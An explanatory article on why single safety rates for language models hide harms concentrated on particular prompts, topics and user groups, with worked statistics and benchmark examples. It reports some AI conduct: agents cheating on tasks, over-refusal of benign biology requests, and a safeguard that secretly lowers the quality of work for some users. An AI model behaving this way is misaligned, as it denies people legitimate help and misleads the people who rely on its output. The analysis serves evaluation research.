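# Why single summary rates in AI safety evaluations can hide harms in the tails

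## What a safety rate averages over

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model on dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a scam or a weapon. A tester decides whether each answer is acceptable and publishes the share that are, called the model's safety rate. Many testers also run a list of harmless prompts to measure over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests.

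Standard safety rates are fairly recent. In *HELM Safety* (2024), Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for prominent models' published results on five safety benchmarks, which are fixed test sets that anyone can run. They found no model with a complete and current set of results, and then ran the tests on 24 models themselves. By December 2026, a buyer could look up safety rates for dozens of models on several public sites.

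A safety rate is a mean, so two models with the same rate can behave very differently on the prompts where they do worst, and towards the people who send those prompts.

### How testers arrive at the number

Evaluators either create the prompts for a safety test or find them in real conversations. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, used software that turns a written safety policy into adversarial prompts, and reported mean safety scores between 52.4% and 86.2% for 20 commercial models over ten domains. MLCommons, an industry consortium, also uses artificial prompts in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Arena, best known for ranking models by users' blind votes, drew on real conversations for its first safety ranking of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). It went through 180,000 conversations and picked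 out 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026).

The list of prompts also determines how much each kind of harm counts toward the rate. If a tester includes twice as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm, fraud counts double. Among the benchmarks that Kaiyom and colleagues brought together, one has 58,492 questions on social bias and another has only 100 prompts on violence and sexual content. If a tester pools all the prompts, those 100 have almost no effect on the rate. If the tester averages the benchmark scores instead, each of the 100 counts as much as about 585 of the bias questions.

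Next the tester collects answers. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and full help the next. The per-prompt failure probability is the chance that a sampled answer to a given prompt is unacceptable. Asking once gives only a yes or no, which is a very rough estimate of that probability. Arena sent each of its 735 requests five times.

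A judge then labels each answer. The judge can be a person, but in large tests it is usually another model, as it was for Arena and for Contreras, who checked the AI rater against human judgments. Tests with the same name can use different judges and different wording. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes two versions of the benchmark. The original wraps each harmful request in one of 16 attack methods and uses its own classifier as judge, while the Stanford leaderboard version presents the request directly and uses a different classifier. Both produce a "HarmBench score", so a reader who compares the two scores is comparing results from different tests.

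Many judges grade responses on a scale, and a cut-off then turns each grade into a pass or fail. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Its original evaluation placed answers on a four-level scale, but the database behind Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page holds only ones and zeros. The cut-off matters most for responses that are only partly safe, which are common. According to 凤凰网, the model acted once before refusing in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, so someone had to decide whether to count those cases as passes.

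Finally, the tester averages the results over prompts and repeated answers, and so also over topics, languages and the kinds of people who would send such requests. MLCommons warns of substantial uncertainty in this step from the sampling of prompts, the judge's errors and the variation in answers to the same prompt. These affect how precisely the tester knows the mean, but even an exact mean would not show how results vary across topics, languages or people.

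### The figures for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good, candid example of current practice. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and the results below are for the model without the extra monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

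The safety rate here is called the "harmless response rate", the share of prompts on which the answer did not help with the requested harm. The prompts span 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian). Anthropic reports one rate for the API, which programmers use to reach the bare model, and another for claude.ai, the consumer website, where a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) includes safety guidance.

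| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |

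Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer to 5.33% of harmful prompts on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai, an elevenfold difference for the same model weights. The ranking of the models also changes, with Opus 5 doing better than Fable 5.1 on the API and worse on claude.ai. A single figure for each model would have to combine the two settings, and the ranking would then depend on how much weight each setting got. Opus 5 would come out ahead only if more than about 37% of harmful requests arrived through the API.

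On the API, Fable 5.1 trails Opus 5 by 1.67 percentage points. Anthropic attributes most of that gap to one policy area, illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 policy areas had equal numbers of prompts (the real split may differ), more than half of the gap would come from one sixteenth of the prompts, and Fable 5.1 would trail Opus 5 by at least 13 points on illegal substances. A gap that large would get a policy team's attention, but the overall difference of under two points looks minor.

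It is less clear how bad these failures were. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one scenario, it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively to catch a wide variety of possible failures, so it marked down many answers that actively discouraged drug use. The rate counts such an answer the same as a complete set of instructions for a weapon.

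The single-question rate also leaves out long conversations, which Anthropic scores separately as the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. On child safety, Fable 5.1 has a harmless response rate of 99.90% for single questions on the API and 84% for whole conversations. Across topics, Anthropic describes the conversation results as comparable to those of Mythos 5 but worse in a few areas. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a public commentary on the card, gives figures for some of these areas. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the rate of safe conversations fell from 94% to 73% for biological weapons on the API and from 96% to 73% for tracking and surveillance, while the rate for cyberattacks stayed at 96%. Anthropic uses a different rubric for each risk area and warns against comparing scores across areas, which is also a reason not to average the scores.

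### One index, or seventeen rates

Outside testers have taken opposite approaches to combining results. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 that combines five evaluations into one score per model. Four of the evaluations are public, and the fifth checks whether models still refuse when faced with common adversarial tricks. A model that refused everything would top a ranking based on refusals alone, so the index takes a weighted mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests the model refused and the share of harmless ones it answered, with more weight on refusals.

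Any such combination lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals count double. A model that refuses 97% of harmful requests and answers 91% of harmless ones scores 95. A model that refuses 94% and answers 97% also scores 95, although it lets through twice as many harmful requests. The choice of which harms to include matters as much as the weights. Artificial Analysis deliberately began with harms that almost everyone condemns and left out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context. That makes each failure easier to interpret, but it also means the score doesn't measure how a model treats different groups of people.

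Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them, reports a separate rate for each of 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that one attack attempt succeeds is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, and the model cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks. Separate rates let readers distinguish these problems, but each rate is still an average. The cheating rate is a mean over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An agent would score 4% if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in one of every 25 runs regardless of scenario. The first agent has a fault that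 its developer can find and fix, while the second is slightly unreliable everywhere. Gray Swan publishes the data for each environment, so readers can see how an agent's cheating is distributed across them.

### Distributions, quantiles and tails

Telling such cases apart takes a few terms from statistics. Imagine that a judge gives each answer a severity score from 0 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic), so that higher always means worse. One chatbot's answers to ten prompts score

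0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 9

and a second chatbot's answers to the same prompts, also sorted, score

1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2.

Both lists add up to 18, so both chatbots have a mean severity of 1.8.

The distribution function F(x) gives the share of prompts whose harm is at or below x. It rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. For the first chatbot, F(0) = 0.4, F(2) = 0.8, F(3) = 0.9 and F(9) = 1. For the second, F(0) = 0, F(1) = 0.2 and F(2) = 1. The function keeps all the information in the list except the order of the prompts, and the mean is one number computed from the function.

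A quantile inverts F, giving the harm value below which a given share of prompts falls. When scores are tied, as here, it is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least that share. The 0.9 quantile is 3 for the first chatbot and 2 for the second. The 0.95 quantile, or 95th percentile, is 9 for the first and 2 for the second. The tail is the small share of prompts, answers or people with the worst outcomes. For the first chatbot, the worst tenth is the single answer that scored 9.

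Changing the cut-off can reverse the ranking of the two chatbots even when their answers stay the same. In the same lists, if the judge fails every answer that scores 5 or more, the first chatbot fails one prompt in ten and the second fails none. If the judge fails every answer that scores 2 or more, the first fails four and the second fails eight.

### Two models that both fail 2% of the time

The next example is a larger test with 1,000 prompts and two invented models. Here, a prompt's harm is the probability that the model fails on it.

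Model A fails every prompt with probability 0.02. Model B fails 980 of the prompts with probability 0.001 and the other 20 with probability 0.951. The expected number of failures in one run of the test is

- for A: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20
- for B: 980 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.951 = 0.98 + 19.02 = 20

so both models have an average failure rate of exactly 2% and an expected safety rate of 98%. B's 20 bad prompts all come from one group of users, which supplies 100 of the 1,000 prompts, so that people in this group meet a failure on about 19% of their requests.

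B fails a twentieth as often as A on 98% of the prompts, but it is close to useless as a safeguard on the remaining 2%. Repeating the test would not alert anybody to this weakness. If answers are independent, A's failure count typically differs from 20 by four or five between runs, and B's by only one or two, so B's rate looks more dependable.

Even a quantile can miss the problem if the tester picks the wrong one. B's 95th percentile is 0.001, against 0.02 for A, because the bad prompts make up only 2% of the test and lie above that point. At the 99th percentile, B's value is 0.951 and A's is still 0.02. An average over the worst cases, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), does not jump like this, because it includes everything beyond the chosen point.

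Real models probably fall between A and B, and Arena's repeated runs hint at where. The model with the worst result, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied with dangerous requests in 44.2% of runs, and 凤凰网 reports that it complied at least once in five tries on 68.3% of the requests. If every request had carried the same 44.2% chance, at least one of five independent tries would have succeeded on about 95% of them. So some requests must have been much safer than the average and others much less safe.

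### When the mean is enough

For some purposes, A and B are equally good. Suppose a company pays a fixed refund for every bad answer and expects a million requests in the same proportions as the test. It should budget for 20,000 refunds with either model. The mean is enough here because the harms add up, each failure counts the same, it doesn't matter who bears the harm, and the test mix matches real use. For dangerous requests, at least one of these conditions often doesn't hold.

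Harms add up when two bad answers do twice the damage of one. This is roughly true of rude replies but not of instructions for a weapon, where the first complete answer does most of the damage and a second copy adds little. Harms also don't simply add up for prompts that only sometimes get a harmful answer, because a person who wants the answer can keep asking until one attempt works. For a determined user, the relevant figure is the average compliance rate over five tries, which was 28.8% across Arena's 15 models, compared with 15% per run.

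Counting all failures equally is misleading when they differ in severity. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* distinguishes understandable failures, for which a sensible developer would not aim for a rate of zero, from failures that should never happen. A pass-or-fail mean counts both kinds the same, so it can stay constant while an update makes mild failures rarer and grave ones more common. Thresholds on the ratio between two groups' pass rates, such as the four-fifths rule in US guidelines, also hide differences, because a gap just inside the threshold counts as no gap.

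Using a mean assumes that it doesn't matter who bears the harm, which is an ethical and sometimes a legal judgment. That assumption fails when a model protects some user groups or languages less well than others. In the worked example, nine-tenths of the prompts come from people for whom B is an excellent model, and their good results offset the bad results of the rest in the average. The people in the smaller group would notice the difference, even though it would not change a refund budget.

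Of these conditions, testers have the least control over how well the test matches real use. MLCommons notes that its prompts do not come from real malicious or vulnerable users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses fixed tests alongside adversarial auditing and monitoring in training and deployment, and describes shortcomings in each. A mismatch does more harm when failures are concentrated on a few kinds of prompt. Attackers look for the prompts that work and share them, and what ordinary users ask for also changes over time. Suppose the kind of request that B handles badly grows from 2% of traffic to 10%. A's failure rate stays at 2%, but B's rises to 9.6%.

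## Failures concentrated on a few kinds of prompt

Model B's 20 bad prompts make up 2% of its test, so they can never add more than two percentage points to its failure rate, however badly B does on them. The same arithmetic limits what any small category can do to a total. Suppose a test has K categories, where category k supplies a share w_k of the prompts and the model fails on a fraction r_k of them. The overall failure rate is

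R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

and, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same, a change in one category moves R by the category's share times the change. This effect is dilution.

Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 prompts are about one kind of weapon, and an update raises the number of failures on those 20 from 1 to 11. The category's failure rate rises from 5% to 55%, but the overall rate rises by only one point. If the overall rate started near 5%, its margin of error was about 1.4 points either way, so someone who saw only the total would reasonably treat the change as noise. Claude Fable 5.1's weakness on illegal substances also looked so minor in its overall rate because it was averaged with results on other kinds of prompt.

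### Claude Fable 5 and an index that missed its refusals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests before the model answers. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that most requests related to biology and chemistry would fall back to the older model. Both statements can be true because most sessions have nothing to do with biology, but a biologist would learn very little from the average about how often the older model would answer their requests.

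Outside testers found very different rates of fallbacks and refusals depending on what they asked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their results. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, and the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

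Vals AI then scored the model twice, once letting Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused and once counting every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, the company's headline number, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took the model from second place to 94th.

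GPQA was not part of the index, so these figures are not an extreme case of dilution, though they look like one. According to the change log on Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) page and the formula preserved in its *Vals Multimodal Index* (2026), the June version combined only finance and coding benchmarks. The index would have been the same even if Fable 5 had refused every GPQA question. The problem was the index's coverage, so a more precise index or a larger sample would not have helped.

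The index did dilute the failures a little. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1 among the benchmarks that the fallbacks mainly affected, and that test made up about 10% of the index. If the index's whole drop of 0.22 points came from Terminal-Bench, the score on that test fell by roughly two points. If GPQA had carried the same weight, its collapse would have lowered the index by almost four points. Vals AI designed the index to measure economic impact in particular industries, so the small drop was probably accurate for a bank or a software company. Vals AI has since added legal and tax work to the index, which still had no science benchmark in November 2026.

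One of Fable 5's safeguards affected an even smaller share of use. Without telling the user, it made the model less effective at some work on building competing AI models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard affected at least 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the figure would be about 3%, a hundred times the overall share.

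Anthropic has since loosened the more visible safeguards. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same 85% reduction for medical and biology questions and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) still found frequent refusals on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. LatchBio, which sells software to biologists and so has an interest in models that answer them, reported that Fable 5.1 refused all of LatchBio's long biology tasks.

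These reports can both be true because the 85% is also an average. Anthropic expected the biggest improvement on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. If such questions made up 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks, the company could reach 85% by fixing all of them and changing nothing for research biologists.

### Gains that cancel losses

A single safety rate, like a weighted index, can also hide losses that are offset by gains. If half of a test's prompts concern fraud and half concern self-harm, and an update cuts the failure rate on fraud from 10% to 4% but raises it on self-harm from 2% to 8%, the overall rate stays at 6%. An increase that was only diluted by other prompts would still raise the overall rate slightly.

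Two developers' models can have similar overall scores but respond differently to particular prompts. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the HarmBench answers of 81 models in HELM Safety. They estimated each model's overall tendency to refuse, then compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar tendencies, prompt by prompt. The two groups still differed on 13 of 398 prompts by more than chance would explain. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. When the researchers matched models on their tendency to refuse each type separately, only one prompt still showed such a difference.

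Models with equal totals probably had different strengths on the three types, and these offset each other in the overall score. Stewart and colleagues are cautious about this because they had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones, and the finer matching might itself remove real differences between the developers.

A tester who has two models' answers to the same prompts can check for cancellation by counting the changes in each direction. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) did this for three successive versions of Claude Opus. Its 141 prompts about biological research form 47 matched triples. The three prompts in a triple ask for the same kind of work, and only the subject's official risk classification changes, from benign to borderline to dual-use (research that could also be used to cause harm). In May 2026, the team gave every prompt to 19 models five times each,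 and a panel of three AI judges labelled the answers.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both refused 75.0% of the time. Of 703 matched answers, three changed from help to refusal and three changed the other way, so the equal rates didn't hide many offsetting changes. From Opus 4.6 to 4.7, 112 answers changed from help to refusal and one changed from refusal to help.

### When a higher refusal rate is worse

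Opus 4.7's overall refusal rate rose to 90.9%. All three versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the increase came from other prompts. Going by the majority of the five answers to each prompt, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of them were benign. A leaderboard that ranks models by refusals would still show Opus 4.7 as the safest Opus so far.

The total conflates two things that a buyer would want to keep apart. If a share h of the prompts deserves a refusal, and a model refuses a fraction T of those and a fraction F of the others, its refusal rate is hT + (1 − h)F. The rate rises when the model catches more dangerous requests and also when it turns away more harmless ones. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, subtracts instead:

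J = T − F.

A model that refuses everything, refuses nothing, or refuses at random has J = 0. A perfect discriminator has J = 1. For their main results, Weidener and colleagues calculate T from the dual-use prompts and F from the benign ones.

| Model | Rank by refusal rate | Overall | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
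| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | joint 3 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 20.7% | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

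Grok 4.20 has the highest J of the 19 models but ranks seventh by refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 ranks first because it refused nearly every prompt. All six models above Grok refused more dual-use prompts than it did, but they also refused between 32% and 92% of the benign ones, and those needless refusals raised their rank.

J also involves a value judgment, because it weights a missed refusal and a needless one equally. Grok helped at least partly with 18.3% of the dual-use prompts, while Sonnet 4.6 helped with none. If helping with a dual-use prompt is more than about 1.6 times as bad as refusing a benign one, Sonnet 4.6 performs better overall. Many people who worry about biological weapons would set that ratio far higher. J also excludes the borderline prompts, which make up a third of the test and on which Grok and the Claude models differ greatly.

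The result also depends on which prompts count as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further prompts that have no legitimate research purpose and that any well-aligned model should refuse. When these are the dangerous class, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, and GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.379 to 0.064. Grok still has the highest J. Gemini usually refuses openly harmful requests but seldom refuses risky ones that look like ordinary research, and neither version of J reflects both patterns.

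Models with similar refusal rates can differ in how much help they give when they don't refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of the dual-use prompts and MiniMax M2.7 refused 14.0%. But Gemini gave full help on 16.2% of the prompts and partial, hedged help on 64.3%, whereas MiniMax gave full help on 64.7%. The team didn't analyse the content of the partial answers, so it's unclear whether they were dangerous.

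The RefusalBench rankings warrant some caution. All five authors work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and say they have encountered refusals on routine tasks, so they may well benefit if developers make models refuse less. They also acknowledge that nobody has established which borderline and dual-use refusals were warranted. If many of the dual-use requests were legitimate, a high T partly reflects over-refusal as well. The paper also uses more than one definition of refusal. The table counts direct and indirect refusals; counting empty or off-topic answers instead of indirect refusals would cut GPT-5.4 Mini's dual-use rate from 42.1% to 31.0% but leave Grok's unchanged. The comparison between Opus versions is more reliable than the rankings because the prompts and developer are the same and almost all of the change is in one direction.

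### How much of the variation lies between prompts

A category breakdown requires somebody to choose the categories, and the chosen ones may not match the model's weak spots. There is a way to measure how unevenly failures fall across prompts without any categories. Score each answer 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Let p be the per-prompt failure probability and m its average over all prompts. The variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen prompt is m(1 − m), and it splits into two parts:

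m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The average of p(1 − p) is the within-prompt variance, which comes from luck in how the model words its answer. The variance of p is the between-prompt variance, which comes from some prompts being worse than others. For the two invented models, with m = 0.02, the split is

- for A: 0.0196 = 0.0196 + 0
- for B: 0.0196 = 0.0019 + 0.0177

so about 90% of B's variance lies between prompts and none of A's does.

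The left side of the equation depends only on the mean. An error bar computed from one answer per prompt is therefore the same for both models, a standard error of about 0.44 points on 1,000 prompts, and can't distinguish them. Vals AI computes its error bars this way for benchmarks it runs once. If a tester reruns the same prompts, only the within-prompt part produces variation, which is why B's failure count barely changed from run to run.

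Two answers per prompt are enough to distinguish A from B. On average, A would fail twice on 0.4 of every 1,000 prompts, and B on 18. Half the share of prompts on which the two answers disagree estimates the within-prompt variance.

The results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 give a rough estimate of how much of the variance in a real system's refusals lies between prompts. The two models gave different outcomes in only 6 of 703 matched answers. If the answers are independent once the prompt is fixed, half of that disagreement rate, about 0.004, is an upper estimate of the models' average within-prompt variance. The total variance at a 75% refusal rate is 0.1875, so about 98% or more of it lies between prompts. Whether these models refuse therefore depends almost entirely on what the user asks. This fits the finding of Weidener and colleagues that 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety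 policy as the reason, which they think points to a filter with a few standard templates. On benign prompts, the four Anthropic models' combined refusal rate ranged from 10.1% for one type of research task to 100% for another, although the second type had only three benign prompts.

When most of the variance lies between prompts, repeating each prompt adds very little information about the overall rate. RefusalBench has 235 answers per model in each risk class and reports Opus 4.5's benign refusal rate as 32.9%, with an interval from 27.2% to 39.2% that assumes all 235 are independent. But the answers come from 47 prompts, and the five answers to a prompt nearly always agree. With a sample size of 47, the interval runs from about 21% to 47%. The jump to 76.6% for Opus 4.7 is still far too large to be chance, but the benchmark can't reliably separate models that differ by ten points.

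B's variance can be split further by user group. The difference between the group that sends the bad prompts and everyone else accounts for only 17% of B's total variance, while differences among prompts within that group account for another 74%. A tester who reported results by group would discover that something was wrong but would still have to look at individual prompts to find out what.

### How few numbers are enough

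There is evidence that a handful of figures can show much of what a safety report needs to cover. If every kind of prompt could hide its own problem, the report would need hundreds of figures, and few people would read it. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. The two lead authors are independent researchers, and the two senior authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

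Item response theory comes from the design of school and aptitude tests. It treats each model as a candidate and each prompt as an exam question, and assumes that

probability of a good answer = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark. They then looked for a smaller set of underlying scores, called factors, to explain why some of the eight abilities rise and fall together.

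In this part of the analysis, which used 134 models, one factor explained 47% of the variance between models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They consider at least two firmly established and the third less certain.

Eight benchmark scores can be reduced to about three without much loss, but not to one. Models that do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous (the correlations are between −0.67 and −0.77). Averaging the three scores therefore cancels much of what they have in common, which is how strictly a model refuses. When the researchers tried to recover the models' ranking on this average from 25 well-chosen prompts, the recovered ranking had a correlation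 of 0.79 with the full one. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, so that all three scores measured strictness. The new average is more coherent, but a high score on it means that a model is strict, which isn't always good.

The 77% describes differences between models in eight abilities, each of which already summarizes hundreds of prompts, so it can't show how a model's failures are spread over those prompts. The researchers also dropped prompts on which all models did equally well or badly, since these don't help to compare models. This would exclude a dangerous prompt that every model answers, even though it might be the most important one in the test.

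Models with matching abilities still behave differently on individual prompts. In 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs of models, a 40-prompt test could not tell the two models apart on any benchmark. The models in those pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Some of these disagreements are noise, because the team collected only one answer per prompt. In repeat runs, results changed on 2.8% of prompts in one benchmark and 25% in another, TruthfulQA. If the other six benchmarks are like the first, noise accounts for roughly 320 of the 1,052 disagreements, and most of the rest are real differences that the ability scores don't capture.

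Stewart and colleagues found more than one dimension even within a single benchmark. A statistical model of HarmBench with separate scores for direct, scenario and copyright prompts predicted held-out answers clearly better than the best model with one score. Copyright prompts differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on what a language model has memorized as well as on its tendency to refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues seem to have left out the copyright prompts, which may partly explain why HarmBench worked so well in their analysis. But when Stewart and colleagues also removed them, separate scores for direct and scenario prompts still predicted answers slightly better than a single score.

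On the other three HELM Safety datasets on harmful requests, almost every model passed almost every prompt. Average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, so these datasets could hardly separate the models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also reports strong ceiling effects and treats safety benchmarks as tests of different harms rather than of one common skill.

A few numbers can therefore describe a model's general character, such as how strict or truthful it is compared with others, but they are a poor guide to isolated weaknesses like B's. Item response theory offers a partial remedy, the person-fit statistic, which flags test-takers who fail easy questions while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried it on models they had instructed to be extra cautious in just one harm category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. It flagged 80% to 100%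 of those runs, but also 10% of normal models. It was much less effective when the instruction applied to every prompt, and nobody has shown that it would catch a model trained to evade it.

The same study found that about ten well-chosen prompts are enough to estimate a model's score on several of the benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. The researchers suggest using the savings to test models more often. Testers could also use them to run more prompts in small, high-stakes categories, where a short test of general character is least useful.

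## Unequal protection across user groups and languages

Model B fails 2% of the time overall, but 19.1% of the time for the group of users who send all the bad prompts it receives and 0.1% of the time for everyone else (0.1 × 19.1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 2%).

### Prompts about a group, by a group, or from a declared member

A prompt can be about a group, such as a request for an essay that demeans Mexicans. Members of a group can write prompts in their own language or dialect, whatever the subject. Or a user can state an identity, perhaps in a stored profile, and then ask about something unrelated. A model can treat groups equally in one of these situations and unequally in another, so each needs its own test design.

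A tester can write a prompt template and change only the name of the group it mentions. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, filled 800 templates of toxic requests with the names of 41 groups and sent them to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Among nationalities, the models refused requests to demean Mexicans most often and requests to demean Americans, Canadians and the French least often. Since the templates were identical, the group's name must have caused the difference.

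To test prompts written by a group, the tester translates or rephrases a fixed set of requests. Because this also changes the wording, the tester has to check that the meaning stayed the same and that the model understood the new version.

Testers can measure the effect of a user's declared identity by putting a short biography before an unchanged question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) used this method with multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography.

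A high refusal rate is also good in some of these tests and bad in others. Refusing to write an insult protects the people it is about, but refusing a science question leaves the person who asked without an answer.

### When one group appears in more toxic prompts

Many datasets don't use matched templates, and some groups then appear in more toxic prompts than others. Suppose a model refuses 80% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about group X are toxic, and 20% of those about group Y, the refusal rates are

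- for X: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 5% = 65%
- for Y: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%

and the whole 45-point gap comes from the mix of prompts. The total can even point in the wrong direction. Here is a second model, tested on the same prompts:

| Group | Refusals, toxic prompts | Refusals, harmless prompts | Refusals, all prompts | Refusals, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (80% toxic) | 75% | 4% | 60.8% | 39.5% |
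| Y (20% toxic) | 85% | 8% | 23.4% | 46.5% |

This model refuses prompts about Y more often in both categories, but it refuses prompts about X far more often in total. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025), Pearson and Yule mentioned similar effects around 1900, Simpson described the paradox in 1951, and Bickel and colleagues applied it in 1975 to suspected sex bias in graduate admissions. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) uses the name "Yule's association paradox" for cases like the first example, where a difference appears in the total but not within the categories.

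The last column of the table shows the usual remedy, composition adjustment. The tester keeps each group's refusal rates for toxic and harmless prompts but applies the same mix to every group, here half and half:

adjusted rate for group C = P(toxic) × P(refusal | C, toxic) + P(harmless) × P(refusal | C, harmless).

The raw refusal rate sometimes matters more than the rate adjusted for the questions each group asks. A nurse who asks mostly about overdoses will get more refusals, even if the model would refuse anyone else who asked the same questions just as often. A developer can use the adjusted rate to check whether the model reacts to the group itself, but the raw rate is closer to what the nurse experiences.

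Pooling can also hide a loss without making it look like a gain. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be fairer on one attribute affects others. The pooled results showed no such effect, but in ambiguous contexts the model got significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

### How large the gaps are in 22 open models

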